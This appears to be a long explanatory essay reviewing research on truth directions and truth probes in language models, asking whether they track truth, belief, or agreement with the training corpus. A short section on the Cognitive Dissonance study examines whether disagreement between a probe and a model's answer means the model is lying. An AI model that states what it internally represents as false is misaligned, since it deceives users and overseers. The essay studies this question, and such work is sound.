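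Talkie is a real case in which the question arises with the weights held fixed. The people who wrote its training text used "computer" for a person, while its users today use it for a machine. Suppose a user asks whether computers need rest, and talkie answers that they do. The answer is true if "computer" means what it meant to the writers, but false if it means what it means to the user. Most people would probably choose the writers' meaning, because they know where the text came from.

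## How predicting text can produce an internal signal for truth

Nobody tells a model during pretraining which sentences are true. The model is penalized only for predicting the next token badly, so false sentences count as much as true ones. Yet researchers often find a "truth direction" in trained models, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way that prediction alone could produce it. The paper's explanation also raises doubt about whether this direction tracks what is true or only what is usually stated in the training text.

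### Do false statements cluster?

Under the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can give "flat" a higher probability, which lowers its penalty when "flat" is the next word.

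To check the hypothesis, Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of documents in which annotators had judged whether each event in the text happened. They kept the 71,274 event mentions that had a definite label, which came from 2,913 documents. About 2.1% of these mentions were labeled "certain-false". If false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same document would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was 0.09%, about twice as high. The variance between documents in the share of false mentions was also 23% higher than chance would produce.

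This is weaker evidence than it looks. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the documents as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) collected them for *MAVEN* from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles. More importantly, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *MAVEN-FACT*, told annotators to judge each event from the text alone. "Certain-false" therefore marks an event that, according to the text, did not happen. In "The army never reached the city", the arrival is a false event, but the sentence may be true. So the figures show clustering among events that didn't happen, as one would expect in an article about a failed invasion, rather than among false assertions. The hypothesis may still be right, since a careless writer probably makes more than one mistake.

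### Four tokens and a hidden bit

Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial corpus to find out whether clustering would be enough to produce a truth signal. Each example has four tokens:

x y x′ y′

Here x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). For each example, a program draws a hidden bit T, which is 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise. If T is 1, both attributes are correct. If T is 0, the program picks both at random from all attributes.

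The model receives the four tokens but not T. The style of an example doesn't indicate T either, so the model can infer T only from whether the first attribute is correct for the first subject.

### How much the hidden bit is worth

Suppose that the model has memorised every correct attribute and now has to predict y′. Let A be the number of attributes. If the model ignores T, the best probabilities it can give are

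P(the correct attribute) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/A

P(any particular wrong attribute) = (1 − ρ)/A

The correct attribute gets the extra (1 − ρ)/A because a random pick is sometimes right. With four attributes and ρ = 0.8, the correct attribute has a probability of 0.85 and each of the three wrong ones has 0.05. A model given the value of T should instead assign the correct attribute a probability of 1 if T is 1, and each attribute 0.25 if T is 0.

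With the usual logarithmic penalty, the averages are

ignoring T: −0.85 × ln 0.85 − 3 × 0.05 × ln 0.05 ≈ 0.59

knowing T: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × ln 4 ≈ 0.28

Knowing the bit therefore saves about 0.31 per prediction. The saving has a simple form when there are many attributes, because random picks are then almost never right by accident:

ignoring T: −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) ln A

knowing T: (1 − ρ) ln A

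The last term is the cost of guessing among A attributes when T is 0. The model pays it either way, so it cancels and leaves

H₂(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This quantity, the binary entropy, measures how uncertain the bit is. It is 0.50 at ρ = 0.8, its maximum of 0.69 at ρ = 0.5, and zero if all examples are of one kind.

A real model has to infer T from the first pair. With four attributes, this inference is uncertain because a random first attribute is right a quarter of the time. After a correct first attribute, the probability that T is 1 is 0.8/0.85, or about 94%. A model that made the best use of the first pair would reduce its loss by only about 0.18. With hundreds of attributes, a correct first attribute is almost conclusive evidence that T is 1, so inferring T reduces the loss nearly as much as knowing it would.

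### Comparing the memorised answer with the text

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a single-layer network can make this inference. When it processes "the capital of France", it adds the memorised answer, Paris, to a running total. It then subtracts the answer given in the text. The two cancel if the text says "Paris", but if it says "Rome", the total is left with a positive entry for Paris and a negative one for Rome.

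A simplified version needs only three numbers: one that is always 1, one for Paris and one for Rome. The network then divides the vector of these numbers by its length, a standard step called normalisation.

| Text | Before normalising | Length | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| France, Rome | (1, 1, −1) | 1.73 | (0.58, 0.58, −0.58) |
| Italy, Rome | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
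| Italy, Paris | (1, −1, 1) | 1.73 | (0.58, −0.58, 0.58) |

After normalising, the first number is 1 for true pairs and 0.58 for false ones, so a cut-off of 0.8 separates them. Before normalising, no straight boundary can separate them, because the two true vectors and the two false vectors have the same sum, (2, 0, 0). If a boundary had both true vectors on one side and both false vectors on the other, the sums would differ. Ravfogel and colleagues prove the general version of this for their network.

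Normalising also makes the model more confident in its next prediction after a true pair than after a false one. After a true pair the vector is short, so dividing by its length gives the memorised answer to the second subject a high score. After a false pair the vector is longer, so that score is lower and ties with the score for the correct answer to the first subject.

### Memorising first

In the main experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer network on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with ρ = 0.99. At this setting, knowing the bit lowers the loss by only about 0.06 per prediction. Within 1,000 batches of 128 examples, the network had memorised the correct attributes and predicted them with near certainty, even in false examples. The truth signal appeared quite abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. Around the same time, the network became less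 confident about the memorised answer in false examples.

This order makes sense, because the network must memorise an answer before it can compare anything with it. The signal took longer to appear when ρ was higher. It still appeared when ρ was 0.999, but not when ρ was 1 and the corpus had no false examples.

Somewhat larger networks, trained on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false, went through the same two phases. The phases overlapped in Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on ordinary text whose developers released copies saved throughout its training. The share of facts it completed correctly rose from 24% at step 3,000 to 55% at step 10,000 and 88% at the end. Over the same period, a probe for whether the preceding statements were true improved from 0.59 to 0.67 and then 0.83, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. But Ravfogel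 and colleagues found no evidence that normalising creates the signal in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. This mechanism may therefore exist only in very small networks, though larger ones might make a similar comparison in another way.

### Tests on Llama 3 8B

Ravfogel and colleagues also gave Llama 3 8B sentences about which languages people speak, and measured the probability it assigned to the correct language at the end of the last sentence. This probability was about 4.5 times as high after true sentences as after two false ones, as the hypothesis predicts.

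A simple classifier could separate true from false sentences in Llama's middle and late layers with over 95% accuracy. To find out whether this signal affects the model's answers, the researchers averaged the activations for true and for false sentences at layer 11 and added three times the difference to the model's activations h:

h + 3 × (average for true − average for false)

This tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences. So the signal does influence what Llama outputs.

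Neither test shows that the signal arose because false statements cluster in Llama's training text. A model that has learned to continue whatever pattern is in its prompt would also continue a run of wrong answers. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possible route, probably not the only one. They also note that their artificial errors are random, while real falsehoods are often specific claims that many people repeat.

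### Agreement with the corpus

In the artificial corpus, Ravfogel and colleagues treat the attribute that occurs most often with a subject as the true one. Their derivation uses g(x) only as the answer that the model has memorised, and no step requires that answer to be correct. One can infer that the same calculation would apply to a corpus in which nearly every document names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the few documents that name another city also give unusual answers about everything else. The network would develop a signal with "Sydney" on the true side and "Canberra" on the false side, because "true" in this model means "agrees with the corpus's usual answer".

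The same holds for the two models trained on laymen's messages about arthritis. Their weights are identical, so if most laymen wrote that arthritis can occur in the thigh, the signal would mark that sentence as true in both models, even if the sentence is false in one of the two communities.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then compared the probability a model gave to the correct solution with the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one that the program that generated the errors could have written. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of this total. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave it 59%. When the errors all followed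 one consistent false rule, the model gave it 49%, showing no preference for the truth. When false solutions of this kind outnumbered correct ones four to one, the model favoured the false solution in 90% of comparisons.

One consistent false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in each problem, did somewhat worse than the correct answer, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The experiments also measured models' outputs rather than a truth signal inside them. But they support the inference from the artificial corpus, since a false system otherwise did as well as the correct one when it was equally consistent and equally common. The implanted facts also support this inference, because training on enough invented documents often made a model's activations for a false claim resemble those for true ones.

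The signal does not seem to mark a claim as true just because many people once believed it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared false claims that people once accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, with false claims on the same topics that people of the time would have rejected. The direction in the model's activations that separated the two groups was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. This result doesn't show whether the signal tracks truth or agreement with today's text, because most of today's text presumably treats the aether as a discarded theory.

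### Groups of reliable writers

A corpus has many writers, and a model may not give them equal weight. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose the persona hypothesis, which holds that models learn to recognise groups of writers who share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Some of these groups are mostly truthful. A model could then follow a truthful group even on a topic where most web pages repeat a myth.

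Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early chat model, on correct answers to questions about common misconceptions. Its share of truthful answers to questions about unrelated facts rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers reduced it to 10%. A fact about blood types doesn't help answer a question about climate, so the training seems to have changed which kind of writer the model imitates. However, many of the questions rest on a false assumption, so the model could instead have learned that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on correct answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

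The researchers also trained small models on equations written by several imaginary agents. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they chose at random which one to call true. In one corpus, two agents nearly always used the true meanings and another nearly always used the false ones. A model trained on this corpus could predict how a new agent would use an operator that the agent had never used in training. In the other corpus, each agent used the true meanings of a different set of operators. The predictions of a model trained on that corpus followed no clear pattern, and it even predicted false answers for the most truthful new agent.

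The researchers chose at random which meaning to call true. If they had swapped the labels, the truthful agents would have become the untruthful ones, and the equations would have stayed the same. One can therefore tell from the equations which agents agree with one another, but not which are right. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with what most experts in a field accept, so under their hypothesis the signal may still be for agreement, in this case with those experts.

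In real life, agreement is better evidence of truth than this suggests. People who are right about something agree because they are describing the same world, but there are many different ways to be wrong. That is also roughly why the correct answer did better against random errors in Krestnikov's experiments. However, people who share a false theory, such as astrologers, can agree just as well.

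A claim's source and its frequency can also influence a model in opposite directions. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models prompts that contained conflicting claims. The models favoured claims from governments and newspapers over claims from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. Because the experiment tested text in prompts, it only suggests how source and frequency might affect training.

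### Facts that constrain one another

Real facts constrain one another, unlike those in the artificial corpus, where the capital of France has no bearing on Churchill's nationality. If Lyon is in France and France is in Europe, then Lyon is in Europe, even if few documents say so. A corpus that usually names Sydney as the capital of Australia might also place the parliament, the high court and the embassies in Canberra. A model that has learned how capitals relate to parliaments would then have some basis for treating the claim about Sydney as false.

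This may be part of why probes could still distinguish the implanted law of gravity from true claims. Krestnikov's results suggest that it offers less protection against a false system that is consistent throughout.

A model can also work out an answer it has not memorised, and could compare the text with that answer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe in Llama 3.1 8B on one-step sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52". When they applied it to statements about which countries cities are in, it scored 0.96 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. So the model has a similar signal for some truths it computes and some it recalls. The evidence is limited, because sums this simple also occur in text, and a probe trained on two-step sums transferred much less well. Still, it suggests that the signal might mark agreement with the answer the model itself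 would give, which usually comes from the corpus but doesn't have to.

### Theorems that no text contained

Some post-training rewards a model for results that a program can check. A proof checker, for example, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, regardless of how many documents assert the theorem. This training can therefore favour a correct answer over the most common one in the training text.

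In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that had appeared in no corpus. One of them refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Many proofs that other problems are hard had relied on it or a stronger version of it. Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's refutation, which came with a computer-checked proof, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that one of its models found the core of another refutation with no human input. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI published an AI-generated method the same month for multiplying whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. Experts had widely believed that nobody could beat that limit, according to a note by the mathematician David Harvey (October 2026).

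A model that could only repeat the corpus's usual answers would not have produced these results. "True" may mean "agrees with the usual answer" in the artificial corpus, but models can reach true conclusions that most of the relevant text doesn't state, and even some that most of it suggests are false.

This does not refute the persona hypothesis, though Joshi and colleagues infer from the hypothesis that models could not be truthful in contexts where their training data contained no true statements. These models had presumably been trained on a great deal of correct mathematics and learned from it what counts as a proof. They may have used methods they learned from the training text to refute opinions expressed in it, as mathematicians do when they refute a popular conjecture.

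The proofs also don't show that an internal truth signal marked the new theorems as true. A system can generate many attempts and keep whatever passes the checker, in which case the checker identifies the valid proofs. A better test would be to take a claim that a model's corpus mostly rejects but that the model could prove, and probe the model on it before it produces the proof.

Most claims have no checker. A model can only learn whether a golfer turned down an offer in 2022 from what people wrote about it. If most of those people were wrong, and nothing else in the corpus conflicted with their story, a signal that arose the way Ravfogel and colleagues describe would mark it as true.

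## What truth probes detect

Researchers usually look for a truth signal with a probe, which takes a model's activations and outputs the probability that a statement is true. For "Tripoli is a city in Libya", a good probe outputs a number close to 1. The reason could be that the statement is true, that the model believes it, that most of the training text agrees with it, or that the model's input treats it as true. These explanations predict the same output for most statements that researchers test, so the most useful results come from statements for which the predictions differ.

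### Training a probe on labelled statements

Researchers start with statements that people have already labelled true or false. They run each one through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the end of a sentence can reflect the whole of it. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

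p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the probe's list of weights and b is a constant. In an example with only two activations, h = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = 0, so the total is 2.5 and p is about 0.92. If the label is "false", the training program shifts w and b to make p smaller. It repeats this process for thousands of statements without changing the model. After training, w points along the truth direction, and the researchers test the probe on new statements.

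*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports 94% accuracy for a classifier of this general kind at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. The best layer varies, so researchers often try many and keep the one that does best on a separate set of statements, as *LUMOS* (2026) does.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an influential early truth probe in 2023. They wrote or generated 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. Their probe was a small neural network instead of a single list of weights. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained it on five of the topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning about one subject.

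Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30B. Their probes also did well on topics left out of the probes' training data, with 81% to 83% accuracy on scientific facts. The original statements contained almost no negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann also tested the probes on negated versions, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. Accuracy on these fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing.

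They next trained new probes on all the original topics, including the scientific facts themselves, plus 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated scientific facts rose only to 53–60%.

A probe that completely ignored "not" would have been right about 18% of the time, because it would have misjudged every statement that it had judged correctly without the "not". The actual scores fall between 18% and chance, so the probes seem to have partly ignored the word. This pattern fits a crude kind of agreement with the corpus, in which "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together with or without a "not". It doesn't fit truth or belief, unless the model believed many contradictions.

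### Finding a direction without labels

A probe trained on labeled statements can learn only from statements whose truth people already know. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

They first turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and record the model's activations for both. The two differ in an obvious way that has nothing to do with truth, because one ends in "yes" and the other in "no". To remove this difference, they subtract the average activations of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and do the same for the "no" statements. Finally, they search for a direction that gives the pair probabilities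 p⁺ and p⁻ with the smallest possible penalty:

penalty = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
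| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows have the same penalty, so the method sorts statements into two groups without establishing which group contains the true statements. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate, so even a useless probe would score at least 50%.

On ten sets of questions, CCS's average accuracy across five models was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a linear probe trained with labels. Another test put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is fairly good evidence that the probe was not just tracking the text in the prompt.

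Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30B with plain facts and their negations. The probes achieved a very low penalty, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, one probe gave an average score of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one. It had learned to detect "not", which is enough to bring the penalty to zero. Subtracting each group's average activations should have prevented this, but the probe had a hidden layer of 100 units, so it could use differences that remain after the averages match.

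### Other properties that fit

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better engineering won't be enough, because many other properties coincide with truth on any usable set of statements. A probe might instead detect whether a sentence is true and easy to check online, whether most Westerners believe it, or whether it is either true or asserted in textbooks. Researchers can label only well-settled statements, and well-settled truths are mostly also widely believed. If some labels are wrong, a probe for what textbooks assert might score higher than a probe for truth. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts included the claim that humans have five senses, which is common in textbooks but not clearly true.

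They make a similar argument about CCS. For any sentence x, the probability of a claim about x and the probability of that claim's denial add up to 1:

Pr(x is true and widely believed) + Pr(x is false or not widely believed) = 1

CCS imposes a slightly different condition. It compares x with the sentence "not x", and neither of them may be widely believed. Hardly anyone has an opinion on whether a particular moon has a magnetic field, so a probe for popular belief would give both sentences a low number, which CCS penalizes. But researchers use ordinary facts, and nearly everyone accepts one sentence of each pair and rejects the other. For these pairs, a probe for popular belief would satisfy CCS as well as a probe for truth would, so Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion still holds.

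*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the same weakness differently. CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, the "yes" or "no", and treats the next most prominent difference as knowledge, though it may be something else.

### Four criteria for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) later proposed four criteria for treating an internal state as a belief. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

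Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. Herrmann and Levinstein require it because they want beliefs to help explain why a model performs well, and false beliefs seldom do. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a model could reasonably believe falsehoods if a developer filled its training text with them. They chose accuracy because it is much easier to test, but allow that reasonableness may suit models trained on specially selected text. By that standard, a model trained only on text from before 1931 could reasonably believe much that is false.

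Coherence requires a probe's readings to fit together. If a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result. The method should also work for combined claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". *Are language models rational?* (2024) questions why anyone should demand coherence of a model trained on internet text, which constantly contradicts itself. That is a fair objection to blaming a model for incoherence, but it is less of a problem for Herrmann and Levinstein, who use coherence to decide whether there is one belief to measure.

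Uniformity requires the same probe to work on different subjects, such as cities and numbers. This requirement is mainly practical, because a probe is most useful on questions whose answers nobody knows.

The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the state when it produces text. In an example from Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper, an uncle is always wrong about the stock market, so his nephew predicts the opposite of whatever the uncle predicts. The nephew's forecasts are accurate and based entirely on information from his uncle, but they are not what the uncle believes, because the uncle buys and sells on his own forecasts. A probe could likewise extract accurate information that the model itself never uses.

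Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on activations from models that, like ChatGPT, process text from left to right. Some probes used activations from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, and others used activations from individual attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

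| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Consistent truth directions across subjects when the training statements were diverse |
| Use | Pushing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed the model's behaviour |

The results were particularly good for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, under which a state needs to do little more than play the right role in the system to count as a belief.

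The result on use counts against the possibility that probes only extract information the model ignores. It supports the view that probes detect belief rather than truth, in the sense that what they detect affects what the model does. But a state that marked what most writers accept could meet all four criteria. It would be accurate on settled facts, fairly coherent and the same across subjects, and using it would help a model predict what people write. Agreement with a corpus that contradicts itself would also probably produce moderate coherence, though imperfect beliefs or imperfect probes could equally explain it.

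### Layers, instructions and unfamiliar wording

Poulis and colleagues investigated when truth directions stop working. They used simple statements about which country a city is in from an earlier study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, as well as that study's variants that add "not" or join two facts. They then wrote harder statements that require counting. They trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

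From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on statements without "not" were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. Between layers 4 and 10, however, they scored close to 0 on statements with "not", ranking nearly every true one below the false ones. So in these layers, the probes were detecting something that "not" reverses. By the middle layers, they did well on both kinds of statement.

This does not seem to explain Levinstein and Herrmann's failures, because they used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, where the problem should have disappeared. The models, statements and probes all differed, and it is not clear which difference matters.

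Probes had more difficulty with counting statements, such as that exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany. A probe trained on such statements scored 0.82 at layer 25, so the activations contained some information about whether the count was right. A probe trained on statements about only two cities scored 0.57 on statements about five, although the facts were of the same kind. This poor transfer counts somewhat against the idea of a single direction for truth or belief. It fits better with a signal that reflects whether a statement matches a remembered answer, since the model is unlikely to have read these counts anywhere. However, the transfer from simple sums to cities suggests that the answer need not be remembered.

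Instructions also changed the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a city, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one. But such instructions made some probes more general. Probes trained on two-step sums transferred poorly to statements about cities at first, but scored an average of 0.96 when the prompts included these instructions. Perhaps the model assesses a statement differently when asked whether it is correct. The largest model in the study had about 9 billion weights, so larger models may behave differently.

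Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed the wording instead of the task. They took true and false statements from four collections and added typing errors, translated them into French and Spanish, or reordered them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured how improbable each version was under the model. They also trained new probes on the altered statements, so any failure can't be due to a probe having been trained only on normal wording.

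For Llama 3.1 8B, probes scored at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, and the score fell steadily as the wording became less probable. Scores also fell in all four model families tested, even on questions the model answered correctly in their original form. This supports the view that probes detect agreement with the corpus, but only in the narrow sense that a familiar sentence is easier to match with what the model has learned. It doesn't support the view that probes simply reflect the number of documents on a topic, because the amount of pretraining text did not explain which topics' scores fell least. Typos also make sentences harder to understand, so some of the decline may have nothing to do with truth.

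### What the preceding text treats as true

Researchers usually give probes one statement at a time. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested probes on statements that follow other sentences. In one example, the prompt first calls the statement that New York is in the northern hemisphere "correct" or "incorrect", and then says that New York has its shortest period of daylight in, for instance, December.

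A model that relied on its own judgement would know where New York is, whatever the prompt called the statement. A model that trusted the text would change its assessment of the answer. For Llama 2 7B, the researchers trained a linear probe on answers without any preceding statements and then applied it to answers that had them:

| | Average when the prompt calls the preceding statements correct | Average when it calls them incorrect |
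|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Wrong answers | 0.24 | 0.41 |

The facts were the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the text. But right answers still had a higher average than wrong ones when the prompt contradicted the facts that supported them, so the probe's output seems to reflect both the claims in the text and what the model had learned in training. In a comparison of two versions of OLMo 7B, the text influenced the version trained to follow instructions more, at least in its later layers.

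When Schouten and colleagues replaced the relevant preceding statements with unrelated ones or random characters, the probe's output changed about as much as it had with the relevant ones. Training the probe on examples with preceding statements roughly halved this effect in some cases but did not remove it. Random characters should not change a belief about daylight or what the text treats as true, so the probe was partly measuring something else.

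They also moved Llama 2 13B's activations for a preceding statement towards "false". The probe's output for an answer that followed from that statement then fell by up to about ten percentage points. So a later statement's position along the direction depends partly on the positions of earlier ones, which is further evidence that the model uses the direction.

These findings are in some tension with the UnifiedQA result, where a run of wrong answers did not lower CCS's accuracy. This may be partly because those wrong answers were to other questions, whereas most of Schouten and colleagues' statements bore on the answer. Relevance can't be the full explanation, though, because random characters also affected their probes.

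A character in a story may believe something that the story makes clear is false. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) found that linear probes on some attention heads of Mistral 7B could detect both what a story's protagonist believed and what was true in the story. A probe trained on narrative text could therefore be detecting a character's belief instead of the model's.

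### Invented words and Bikini Bottom

In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used two kinds of statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Unfamiliar statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", contained invented words that should not occur in any training text. Fictional statements, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", came from well-known stories. Bikini Bottom is where the cartoon character SpongeBob lives.

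The P-StaT method first trains a probe to separate true statements from everything else. It then relabels one kind of made-up statement as true, retrains the probe and counts how many actually true statements the first probe classified as true but the retrained one does not. The researchers applied it to 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. As a control, they also relabelled random numbers that resembled activations.

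| Subject | Unfamiliar statements relabelled | Fictional statements relabelled | Random numbers relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Uses of medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Definitions of words | 32.7% | 4.1% | 2.6% |

Dies and colleagues call these changes retractions of beliefs, which is misleading because only the probe changed. The model's weights and activations stayed the same. The figures measure how hard it is to put the made-up statements on the true side of the probe's boundary without misclassifying true statements. This was very hard for word definitions, which suggests that the probe can't easily separate "Dostab is a scencer" from a real definition. For cities, random numbers had nearly as large an effect as invented places, so that result means little.

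The fictional statements are more informative. Most text that mentions Bikini Bottom places it in the Pacific, but the model's activations for fictional statements were well separated from those for factual ones, both true and false. So the activations differ between what people assert as fact and what they say within a story. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that probes detect agreement with the training text, in which any frequent statement would register as true. A better version, in which probes detect what people usually assert sincerely, remains possible.

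The researchers also ran a version that did change the text given to the model. They put 100 made-up statements before a true one in the prompt and asked the model whether the true one was correct. After unfamiliar statements about cities, models withdrew an earlier answer of "true" for 36.3% of the true statements, compared with 26.1% after fictional ones. The gap was only about three percentage points for medicines and words. The preceding text clearly affected the answers, but reading 100 made-up statements may also have confused the models about what the question meant.

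### When the probe and the answer disagree

If a probe indicates that a statement is false while the model outputs that it is true, one possible explanation is that the model is lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this interpretation on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models that were small even then. For GPT-J, the probe was more accurate than the model's own answers on one set of factual claims (71.0% to 50.4%), on science questions (88.6% to 84.1%) and on general questions (62.5% to 61.8%).

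In most disagreements, either the probe or the model had low confidence. If the model were lying, one would expect both to have high confidence and only the probe to be right, but such cases were common only for the factual claims. Often the probe did better because its probabilities matched its actual accuracy more closely. It also had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples, which the model was not. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, it beat the probe on two of the three sets.

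Another reason for disagreement is that a model's momentary belief can conflict with what it has stored in its weights. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) used probes to read whether a model "believed" an answer while producing it. This momentary belief often differed from what the model answered when asked about the same fact directly. Pushing the activations towards disbelief made the model more likely to take its answer back, so the momentary belief meets the criterion of use. A probe reading of "true" may therefore be correct about the momentary belief but wrong about what the model has stored.

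### A test with common misconceptions

To find out which explanation is right, researchers need false claims that most of the training text supports. They could train a probe only on uncontested facts and then test it in three situations. In the first, the model has learned one of these false claims but bases its decisions on the truth. In the second, it bases its decisions on the false claim. In the third, most of the training text contradicts the false claim and the model does not act on it, but the claim comes after a passage that assumes it is true.

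| What the probe detects | Corpus supports the falsehood, model acts on the truth | Corpus supports the falsehood, model acts on it | Only the preceding passage supports the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Low | Low | Low |
| The model's belief | Low | High | Low |
| Agreement with the corpus | High | High | Low |
| What the current text treats as true | No prediction | No prediction | High |

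The table shows the number each kind of probe should give the false claim, assuming the claim means the same in the model as it does to the researchers.

The implanted false facts provide some evidence about the second situation. Models acted on many of them, and the models' activations for these claims often resembled their activations for true ones. This is evidence against probes detecting truth, but it doesn't show whether they detect belief or agreement with the corpus. The first situation would show which, but it is the hardest to find.

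Existing collections of misconceptions are of limited help here. Haller and colleagues trained probes on the labels of one such collection, TruthfulQA, and the probes did better than chance on it, but they could have learned what a misconception sounds like. A common misconception also may not be the usual answer in the corpus, because many web pages repeat a myth only to correct it. Haller and colleagues looked up how often phrases occurred in OLMo's published training text. This test would also require separating passages that assert a claim from those that reject it, since "it is a myth that humans have five senses" contains the myth word for word.

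The researchers would then need evidence of the model's belief that doesn't come from the probe. They could infer the belief from many related decisions, as Smolin and Wilder did with kidney disease. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue more generally that methods for looking inside a model are too fragile to establish its beliefs unless researchers ground them in behaviour. They are right about this test, because without the decisions nobody could tell the first situation from the second.

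If natural misconceptions don't provide enough cases, researchers could create more by training a small model on the imaginary corpus, in which Sydney is usually called Australia's capital but the embassies are in Canberra. Suppose the model then sent people who needed an embassy to Canberra and treated Canberra as the capital in its other decisions. A probe that still gave "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a high score would be detecting agreement with the corpus.

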